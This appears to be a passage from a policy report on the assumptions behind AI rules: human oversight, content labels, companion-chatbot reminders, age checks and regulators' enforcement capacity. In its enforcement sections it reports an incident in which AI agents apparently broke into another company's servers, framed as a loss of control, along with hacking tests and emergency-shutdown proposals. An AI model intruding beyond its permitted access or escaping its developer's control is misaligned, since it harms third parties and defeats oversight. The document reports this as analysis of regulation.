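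*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known critique of such rules and concerns their use by public authorities. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, and wrote that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The documents rarely cited evidence for this, and those that discussed the evidence usually included doubts. Green concluded from the research available at the time that people could not reliably oversee algorithms, and that requiring them to do so made matters worse because an agency could adopt a faulty tool and blame the junior official who approved its decisions. He wanted agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, in effect a compulsory assumption register.

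The Commission's own researchers have since tested the assumption on professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. A third decided alone, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

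Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as much as the others followed the fair one. People deciding alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, but this reluctance did not prevent the discrimination.

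Participants also had a reason to follow the generic AI. The experiment paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately. Over 91% of its predictions were correct, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An overseer at a real bank has the same incentive, which is a reason to take the experiment seriously. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, calls human oversight alone "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The AI Act was already law by then, and the text that came into force in July 2026 shows no change to Article 14, on human oversight.

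*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports an American experiment in which 528 participants screened CVs for 16 occupations, picking three of five candidates to interview each time. Without an AI, or with a neutral one, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, so preparation can help a little.

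The CVs probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally qualified, so participants had no reason to reject any particular recommendation. The European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores. If this explanation is right, a biased AI has the most influence when candidates are similarly qualified, which is also when a recruiter most wants advice. An overseer can't detect the bias from one such decision, because choosing any one of five equally good candidates is not a mistake, so someone has to look at hundreds of decisions together to see it.

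Medical studies come closer to measuring whether overseers catch errors, because a diagnosis can be plainly wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

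Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal advice on six invented cases, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. Doctors with access to the flawed advice scored 14 points lower on diagnostic accuracy, after adjustment. That is an average over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI and no untrained group, so it can't show whether flawed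 advice is worse than none, or how much the course helped.

Explanations may not solve the problem either, though Article 14 refers to tools for interpreting a system's output. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of AI in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians images that explained the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce this loss.

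*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows why people can still oversee a useful AI poorly. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The same data are much less encouraging as a test of oversight. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had been right in 48 of those before they saw its answer, but were right in only 31 afterwards. They therefore caught about a third of its errors, even though they had answered first, which should have made errors easier to spot. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where the AI was right. The AI alone would have scored 87.5% on these questions,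 higher than the physicians scored when checking its answers. Exam questions favour an AI, however, because a doctor with a real patient can notice things that nobody typed in.

Citations made the physicians more willing to accept good advice and less able to resist bad advice. When their initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the AI's answer, and someone already half convinced may read a source more generously. Removing the citations therefore might not lead physicians to keep their correct answers as often as 23 times in 25.

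Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. A company could supply a stop button, a training course and a screen of explanations, and still leave two-thirds of the errors uncorrected. A testable version of the assumption is that overseers will catch at least 80% of the errors planted among their normal cases, though the right figure depends on how much harm an error does. If overseers fall well short of that figure, a regulator should stop counting them as a safeguard, require the system itself to be more accurate, and check its decisions in bulk for bias.

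The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each independently catches a third of the errors, together they catch 56%, but the second person adds almost nothing if the same convincing errors fool them both.

### Labels on AI-generated content change what people believe

People can learn from a label that an AI wrote a message and still be just as persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. Each participant then read a message in favour of the policy, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written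 it, a second group that a human policy expert had, and a third group nothing about the author.

Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, while 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points, and the label made almost no difference to this. Labelled messages raised support by an estimated 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones, with a 95% range from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. If the label weakened the message at all, it probably removed less than a fifth of its effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

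The label in the experiment described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than a label required by law would be. The researchers also chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, and corrected factual errors in the messages. A reader who ignored the label therefore made no mistake, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. The experiment is strong evidence that people do not discount an argument merely because an AI produced it, but much weaker evidence about whether a label would help them resist a lie.

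Some studies have found a penalty for AI authorship, but many of them measured what people thought of a message rather than whether it changed their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. In another, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. A regulator who relies on studies of what people thought of a message may overestimate the effect of labels.

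If labels did reduce belief, they could make honest publishers who comply with the law less credible without affecting propagandists who ignore it. Altay and Gilardi (2023) found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them.

California's labelling law covers images, video and audio, but not text. Labels have a better chance of working on these media than on text. A video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence only if a camera recorded it, so anyone who learns that an AI made it ought to stop believing it. Whether people do so needs its own test. Supporters also want the law to do more than make viewers sceptical. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes a campaigner who praises the law's "clear rules for provenance and disclosure", and knowing where a video came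 from is useful to a newspaper or a court even if most viewers ignore the label.

The law has already changed once since it took effect. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), from 2 August 2026 the law required companies whose AI systems had over a million monthly users to embed a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in their output, let users add a visible label, and provide a free tool for detecting the company's AI content. Two weeks later, Compliance Week ran an article by Gonzalez (2026) headlined *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*.

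On 30 September an amendment, SB 1000, became law with immediate effect. The text published by CalMatters (2026) removes the visible-label option and the threshold of a million users. It replaces the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool" and requires the hidden disclosure only as far as technically feasible. It also describes the technology for tracing AI content, on which the law depends, as "still developing".

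Some of these tools exist. Google's Gemini app, for example, has been able to check images for Google's hidden watermark since November 2025. But the law only requires each company's tool to recognise content from that company's system. Someone who receives a video has to suspect that it is AI-generated, know that such tools exist, guess which company's AI might have made it, and upload it to that company's tool. If the tool finds nothing, the video may still come from another company's AI.

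The law currently assumes that ordinary people will investigate what they watch, and it no longer requires AI companies to offer a label that viewers can see. This should matter less from 1 January 2027, when large online platforms must detect the hidden data and show it clearly to users. Until then, a useful figure for the assumption register would be the share of people who check an AI-generated video without being told to, which is probably tiny.

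### Reminders that a chatbot is not human protect its users

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. Some require repeated notices during long conversations, as California's SB 243 does every three hours for minors. Washington's law also requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human.

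The legislators had a serious reason to act. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, cited the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. A reminder costs a company almost nothing and can correct a misunderstanding if a young child takes a chatbot for a person or the chatbot claims to be one. Besides reminders, all 12 laws require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users to help.

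But most people who open a companion app know they are talking to a program. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet when she tried it she asked him to leave the room. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the app used by the boy in Florida displayed a line above every chat saying that everything the characters said was made up. His death shows that someone can form a dangerous attachment to a chatbot despite a permanent disclaimer. It doesn't show that such notices are useless, since nobody hears about the teenagers they help.

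The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could even harm some of them. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so the reminder may encourage them to confide more. It may also be painful for someone with no one else to talk to, because they are being told that their only confidant can't care about them. If that person turns to the chatbot when distressed, a reminder meant to end the conversation could prolong it.

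One experiment supports part of this argument. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when told that a reply came from an AI. Reminding users that they are talking to an AI may therefore take away some of the comfort that a chatbot gives. Legislators might welcome that if it sends a teenager back to friends, but not if the teenager has no friends to turn to. The experiment can't show which of these would happen, because it measured reactions to a single reply rather than a relationship lasting months.

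The other half of SB 243's message is a reminder to minors to take a break, and social media companies have tried similar prompts. According to court documents that NPR reported in 2024, TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. This 1.4% fall suggests that a prompt teenagers can dismiss will not get many of them to stop, although a video feed differs from a companion chatbot, and the chatbot's reminder includes more than a notice that time is up.

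The reminder may also reach few of the people it is meant for. Under SB 243, it is due after three hours of continuing interaction. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 50 minutes at a time, six times a day, spends five hours with it but may never see the reminder, depending on how the company defines a break in the conversation. Even when the reminder appears, the chatbot could easily undo its effect if its next message urges the user to stay. Most of the state laws try to restrict such emotional manipulation of minors, and those clauses may do more good than the reminders.

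The average effect across all users could hide harm to a few. If a reminder shortens most conversations by a minute but makes one user in fifty feel worse, a company's usage figures will show a modest success. Any trial of reminders therefore has to measure how isolated users are beforehand and report results for isolated users separately.

### Age checks keep minors out

Protections for minors work only if a provider knows which of its users are minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, most of the 12 state laws apply their stricter rules only to users who the provider knows, or should know, are under age. This gives providers a reason not to find out users' ages, just as an incident deadline that starts on discovery gives developers a reason to investigate less. Colorado and Georgia require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, though Georgia requires them only in proportion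 to the risk of sexually explicit content. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* reports that California has also enacted an age-assurance requirement for companion chatbots available to children.

The United Kingdom and Australia adopted large-scale age checks earlier, for other services. Since 25 July 2025, websites that show pornography in the UK have had to use "highly effective" checks, such as a scan of the user's face or an identity document. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that visits to Pornhub from the UK fell by 47% in the first two weeks. Over the same period, many people started using VPNs, which make a device appear to be in another country. According to Ofcom, the British regulator, VPN apps had about 650,000 daily users before the change, over 1.4 million in mid-August and about 900,000 by November.

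People clearly responded to the rule, but neither figure shows how many minors it kept out. The fall in traffic includes adults who did not want to upload a passport and went to a site that ignored the law, as well as people who still visit Pornhub through a VPN that makes them appear to be in the Netherlands. The number of VPN users doesn't distinguish minors from adults. In terms of the formula for a rule's effect, these figures can't separate a reduction in risk from risk moved elsewhere.

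Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 began on 10 December 2025. Platforms are responsible for enforcing it and face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This is good evidence that large companies will act when the fine is big enough. But children often have several accounts, including some they no longer use, and the count doesn't include accounts that platforms missed or that children opened afterwards. A better measure would be the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who still use each platform, based on surveys whose answers are kept from their parents and teachers.

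The Australian results may overstate how well a ban would work for chatbots. A teenager gains little from joining a social network that their friends have had to leave, so each removal gives everyone else less reason to evade the ban. A chatbot is just as entertaining if the user's friends don't use it. There are also many more chatbots than social networks, including open models that run on a home computer without proof of age. And because American rules differ between states, a VPN user may only need to appear to be in another state, not another country.

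Other differences make age checks on chatbots easier. Users tell a companion chatbot about their school, their exams and their parents, which gives the company far more evidence of their age than a pornography site has. Minors may also have less reason to cheat if failing the check only switches on a safer version. British teenagers had to evade the check or get nothing, whereas California's rules for chatbots include default settings that only a parent can change. The British and Australian figures can reasonably serve as a warning that people will look for ways round a check, but not as an estimate of how many minors will succeed.

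Errors in age checks also affect adults. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are minors, and its age check mistakes 15% of minors for adults and 5% of adults for minors. Then 150,000 minors get through, while 450,000 adults have to prove their age or accept a children's version. A stricter check would catch more minors but annoy more paying customers. A company free to choose a "commercially reasonable" method will be tempted to choose a lenient one, so a rule should cap the share of minors who may get through.

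### Warnings about extreme AI risk distract from present harms

Critics of the attention given to extreme AI risks, such as human extinction, often say that it distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. If they are right, a government that publicises the dangers covered by SB 53 could weaken support for rules on hiring tools or chatbots. The claim resembles behavioural fatigue, except that it treats concern, rather than cooperation, as a limited stock that people use up. Both ideas sound obvious, and people have used both in policy arguments without measuring either effect.

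*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out as a formal argument the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from AI's current harms. The first premise is that the discussion has effects such as increasing hype and investment and making technology executives more prominent. The second is that these effects draw attention away from real harms today. The paper questions both premises. It argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and may also have caused the worry about existential risk. Even if the discussion did increase investment, people would not necessarily do less about current harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down present problems.

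The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms is a prediction about the public, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with, so that concern had room to fall if the claim were correct.

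Behavioural assumptions should be tested this way. Someone stated this one clearly enough that it could be proved wrong, and it failed when an experiment compared people who had read the warnings with people who had not. But reading a few headlines in a survey is not the same as reading them every day for a year. People can also say that they are worried about two problems but have time to write to their representative about only one.

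The claim may still be true of institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, notes that the experiment does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of days for hearings and a regulator has a fixed budget, so one subject can displace another even if voters care about both.

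Recent legislation gives the institutional version little support. California's governor signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, about two weeks apart in the autumn of 2025. The European Union did postpone its rules on hiring and credit systems, but mainly because the technical standards were late. The amendment that postponed the rules also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which is a present harm. Legislators might still have done more about present harms if nobody had warned them of extinction. To test this, a researcher could count the hearing days, staff and research grants devoted to each subject over several years, and check whether increases for one came with cuts to the other.

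## What AI rules assume about regulators

Lawmakers also assume that the authority enforcing a rule will be ready when the rule takes effect, will be able to detect violations, will act on them, and will ask for changes if the rule turns out to be badly designed. New York City's hiring law shows how much can depend on these assumptions, since the agency enforcing it received two complaints in two years.

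### The authority will exist and have staff on time

The AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to the EU's member states. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems on sale or in use, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify some high-risk systems. The day before the deadline, the European Commission said in *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025) that these authorities had to be in place.

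Most countries missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week beforehand the majority were behind schedule, and many had not announced their choices or had not written them into law. *Ready, Set, Regulate* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reported that in September only seven of the 27 countries had set up the single point of contact that the Act also requires. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had named both authorities and six that had named neither. The other 12 had a bill pending, had made an announcement or had appointed one authority. The prediction was therefore still wrong for two-thirds of the EU more than ten months after the deadline. The September figure counts points of contact, so comparing it with the June figures can't show how fast countries caught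 up.

How much this matters depends on which rules already apply. The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which also gave the late countries 16 more months to prepare. But the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible that August. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) pointed out that the Act does not clearly give regulators the power to impose these fines in a country that hasn't passed its own enforcement measures. A company using a banned system in such a country has little to fear from the national regulator.

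The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine the companies that develop them. In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, including technologists, lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. That total doesn't show how many of them could find a flaw in a developer's safety tests. The Office also has other work, such as promoting the use of AI in Europe.

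In a smaller example, the New York City Council passed laws in 2025 that required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. The office was to assess the algorithms that city agencies use and take complaints from the public. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reported shortly before the start of the school year that the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

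An agency that has money for a post may still not find a qualified person to fill it, because AI companies want to hire the same people. Of the twelve people who wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. One of the group's advisers has joined OpenAI. Three career moves are weak evidence, but a drafter who assumes that an agency will hire specialists should at least compare the agency's salary with what a developer pays.

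### It will be able to detect violations

A regulator can check compliance with some duties by reading a public document. The Midas Project did this when it looked for the risk assessments that OpenAI had promised to publish.

It is much harder to check whether a developer follows its framework, whether its monitoring works, or how many incidents it decided not to report, because the regulator needs access to models, internal logs or staff. An agency that can only read documents may therefore find near-perfect compliance while missing the violations most likely to hurt someone.

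Hugging Face, not a regulator, detected the July 2026 break-in. When 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, they based their account on "public reporting", citing news articles and the two companies' online posts (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026).

The legal power to demand information helps regulators, but it doesn't guarantee that they will get it. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI replied to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and shared information. A court can settle the dispute, but the state may wait months for records it wanted in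 October.

Self-reporting is easier for a regulator to arrange than access, and New York City has relied on it to oversee its own agencies. In 2023 the State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticised "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance after examining a sample of agencies that included the police, the schools and the child welfare agency. His 2026 follow-up found that by April the city had only partly carried out his recommendations. It had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. But Route Fifty reports that the city still relied on agencies to say which AI tools they used, and had no complete inventory. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns.

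These agencies belong to the same city government as the office that collects the reports, and they have no trade secrets or shareholders to protect. If self-reporting leaves gaps even under these conditions, a regulator should expect larger ones when it asks a company to report something that could lead to a fine.

The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. Agencies may have reported more fully, or they may have bought more AI. A second list would help to tell which. Suppose agencies report 40 tools and an auditor finds 30 in their invoices, 20 of which are also on the agencies' list. The agencies reported two-thirds of the tools the auditor found. If they reported the same share of all their tools, they have about 60, of which 20 are unreported. This estimate will be too low if the tools that agencies forget to report also tend to have no invoice,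 which is likely for free chatbots.

Outside auditors could eventually do some of this work for California. One new law, SB 813, creates state-approved organisations to assess AI models for safety, and another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The criteria for approving the organisations are due in May 2027, and the register starts in 2029.

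### It will act when it finds a violation

State officials responded to the Hugging Face intrusion faster than the record of New York's hiring law would suggest. In their letter of 3 August, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and make sure no employee suffered for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. They also demanded that it stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed it could run them safely.

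None of the 15 comes from California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws. Instead of frontier AI laws, they cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that they said OpenAI might have violated. A letter can't force a company to stop a test, but OpenAI would risk court sanctions if it destroyed the records and a lawsuit followed.

California took longer to act but went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served the subpoena at the end of that month, and sued on 16 November, four months after the intrusion. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put people at risk by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The title page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, both far older than SB 53. He could not rely on SB 53's reporting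 duty because, in the state's view, it did not cover the intrusion.

The older Unfair Competition Law may even be a bigger threat than SB 53. It allows a court to impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the maximum penalty for 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one. Californian courts have sometimes counted each misled consumer as a separate violation, and ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowing some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

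No penalty under SB 53 has become public in the law's first eleven months. The attorney general has to seek penalties in court, so a secret one is unlikely.

An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Whatever the merits of the case, the company has a point about incentives. Bonta's complaint cites losses of control that OpenAI itself admitted to, so a rival might decide to count its own incidents less carefully. Legislators could reduce that risk by lowering the penalties for incidents that a developer reports promptly and raising them for incidents it conceals.

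The lawsuit is good evidence that California will act on a famous case with an identifiable victim, but weaker evidence about other regulators, because Attorney General Bonta's office had unusual experience with AI companies. The office spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's restructuring before announcing in October 2025 that it had won concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In January 2026 it sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images, and by February Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

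The lawsuit is also weak evidence of what happens when a company breaks a rule and nobody gets hurt. The Midas Project has made two allegations under SB 53, and neither has led to a known penalty. That may be because OpenAI complied with the law, or because an office with limited time prefers a case about hacking to one about a missing document.

### It will learn and revise

SB 53 was partly an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. As Ziosi and co-authors explain, this was meant to ease a dilemma for lawmakers, who risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The Hugging Face intrusion was the sort of evidence the law was meant to produce, but the state had to learn about it from voluntary disclosure and the press.

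California still responded quickly. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The recommendations came out two months later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and widen incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

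The legislature has to pass these proposals before they bind anyone. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an urgent start. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would begin in January 2028, about 18 months after the intrusion. Newsom leaves office a year earlier, in January 2027. A state can therefore take a year and a half to correct a fault in its law that it identified within weeks. The proposals also rest on new assumptions about regulators. Emergency shutdown, for instance, works only if an official can judge within hours whether a model is dangerous enough to turn off.

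A regulatory sandbox lets the regulator learn how a new system behaves, and where the rules cause trouble, before something goes wrong. A company tries out the system for a limited time under the regulator's supervision, often with relief from some rules. The AI Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed this deadline as well.

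The best figures on uptake of regulatory sandboxes come from British finance. In the first year of its sandbox, from 2016 to 2017, the Financial Conduct Authority received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms ran a test. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues later found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms raised 15% more capital after entering than firms that had not entered. Companies wanted to take part and investors approved, but these figures don't show whether the regulator learned anything or whether customers were safer.

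A more useful measure of a sandbox is how often the regulator changes a rule, or its advice, because of what it saw there. By that measure, even a sandbox with few participants can be worthwhile. Spain chose 12 high-risk AI systems for its sandbox in April 2025, and in December it published 16 guides to the AI Act that drew on the sandbox. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy started with mental health chatbots and worked closely with only a few companies, but its work contributed to a 2025 state law on such chatbots.

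Companies volunteer for regulatory sandboxes, and those with badly made products have good reason to stay away. A sandbox can therefore show whether conscientious companies are able to comply with a rule, but not whether careless ones will.

### Slow starts

It may be unfair to judge a regulator on its first year or two. New regulators have to hire people, write procedures and choose cases they can win, and a law may change what companies do before anyone pays a fine.

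Enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, supports both parts of this argument. The law took effect in May 2018, but Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies in Europe, did not fine any of them until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion. Someone judging the regulator by its first two years would have underestimated what it could eventually do.

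Companies also reacted before the fines. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018, the number was back to about its earlier level. One plausible explanation is that websites cut back because they expected strict enforcement, and relaxed when they didn't see it. If so, a regulator has to enforce a new law within months to sustain early compliance.

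Early compliance with New York City's hiring law was much lower. A few months after enforcement began, few of the employers that researchers checked had posted an audit, though some of the others may have been exempt. Penalties probably explain part of the difference. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whereas the city's fines are small for a large employer. Compliance with SB 53 probably falls in between, because large developers know about the law and publicly argue that they comply, but can easily afford its fines.

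A regulator's slow start does the least harm when violations leave evidence. An official hired in 2027 can still see that a company failed to publish its framework in 2026, but has nothing to investigate if the company deleted the logs of what its AI agents did. If the regulator won't be ready when a law takes effect, the law should therefore require companies to keep records from the first day, even if every other duty begins later.

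### Checking an agency before the law passes

A drafter can test whether an agency will have enough staff with one line of arithmetic:

*employees needed = expected filings × hours per filing ÷ working hours per employee*

The figures below are illustrative. They are for a hypothetical office like California's that receives quarterly risk summaries from 12 large developers and 40 incident reports a year. Each employee has 1,500 hours a year for this work after holidays, training and meetings. The last two rows are alternatives for what might happen if the state also required reports of near misses and each developer had 80 a year.

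| Work | Hours a year | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 48 summaries, 40 hours each | 1,920 | 1.3 |
| 40 incident reports, 30 hours each | 1,200 | 0.8 |
| 960 near misses, 30 hours each | 28,800 | 19.2 |
| 960 near misses, half an hour each, plus 30 hours for one in 20 | 1,920 | 1.3 |

The existing duties need about two people. Adding near misses raises that to 21 if the office investigates every one, but only to between three and four if someone can pick out the serious cases in half an hour. A legislature that wants wider incident reporting is therefore also predicting how well the office can sort reports. That prediction belongs in the assumption register, along with the sorting method and the number of posts.

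Annual averages don't account for urgent reports. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident that poses an imminent threat to the public. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so keeping one AI specialist on duty at all times would take almost six employees, even if no report ever came. The Office of Emergency Services already has staff answering calls day and night, but they can't be expected to judge whether an AI system has escaped its developer's control. An on-call rota would be cheaper, provided the office employs enough specialists to fill it.

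The drafter should also ask who will read the first report and when that person can start. If the law takes effect in six months and the agency usually takes nine to fill a post, it won't be ready at its usual pace. The legislature can still move the date or borrow staff from elsewhere.

Finally, the agency's lawyers could spend an afternoon on a few invented incidents, saying for each one whether the company would have to report it, which law would let them act, and what they would do the next morning. If California's lawyers had done this in 2025 with a case in which AI agents broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, they would have found that SB 53 didn't require a report.

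## How to test an assumption with trials and pilots

When a rule will affect thousands of people or companies, its drafter can try it on some of them first. Asking experts is quicker, but they often misjudge the size of an effect. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares behavioural scientists' forecasts with the results of trials of nudges, small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter. The scientists expected the average nudge to increase the proportion of people doing what it encouraged by 4.98 percentage points. The trials found an increase of 1.61 points, about a third of the forecast.

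The right test depends on which prediction looks weakest. The figures below are rough guides for simple cases.

| Test | Prediction it suits | Size, time and cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension test | People understand a notice or definition | 100 people, a few days, under $1,000 | Whether they would notice it or act on it |
| Test calls and mock complaints | An organisation handles requests properly | 30 calls, about five hours of work | Whether real people will complain |
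| Trial of a draft rule with companies | Companies can do what the text asks | 10 to 50 companies, one to four months, plus recruitment | Whether unwilling companies would comply |
| Randomised trial | A measure changes behaviour | Hundreds to tens of thousands of people, 7 to 11 months, half a year of staff time | What happens after the trial ends |
| Staged introduction | The rule works in real use | Everyone the rule covers, a year or more, mainly the cost of collecting data | Long-run effects, once the rule covers everyone |

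### Notices, hotlines and staged starts

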